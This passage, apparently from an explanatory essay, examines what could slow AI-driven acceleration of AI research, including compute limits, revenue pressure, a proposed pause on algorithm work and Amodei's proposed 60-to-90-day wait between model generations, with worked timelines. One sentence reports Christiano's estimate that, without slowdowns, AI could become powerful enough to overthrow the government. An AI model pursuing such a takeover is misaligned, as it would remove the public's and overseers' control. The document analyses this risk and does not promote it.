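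They see a growing gap between AI capabilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and cite the rejection of the agents' papers in the test on unpublished research questions. They plan to repeat such tests with newer models.

Slow adoption could also slow AI research. Companies pay for chips partly with revenue, so if hospitals, banks and factories took a decade to reorganise around AI, the money for new computing power would grow more slowly. This would matter little if software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, but it could matter a great deal if Erdil is right to doubt that.

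### Slowdowns that people choose

Diminishing returns would slow an AI company whatever anyone wanted. People could also decide to slow down, but most forecasts of acceleration leave this out. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, makes a similar assumption in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he said that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that AI could become powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. A pause in 2027 would therefore not show that these forecasters were wrong about the feedback loop.

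Some decisions restrict computing power, as when local opposition stops a new data centre. Companies also have to divide their chips between customers and research, since the same chips can't serve customers and run experiments at once. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers thought the need for revenue would push companies to sell access to systems that could speed up AI research.

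Other proposals would restrict research directly. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would affect the software loop itself. Having fewer data centres would have little effect on that loop, because it could accelerate without new chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, six generations take just under a year without a wait. They take about 21 months with a 60-day wait between generations and about 26 months with a 90-day wait.

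A 90-day wait would also limit progress to about four generations a year, however fast the research became, though each generation could still be a larger step than the last. The wait would delay progress less if older models and human researchers kept working during it. A company could avoid the wait entirely by releasing many small improvements, unless the rule defined "much stronger" carefully.
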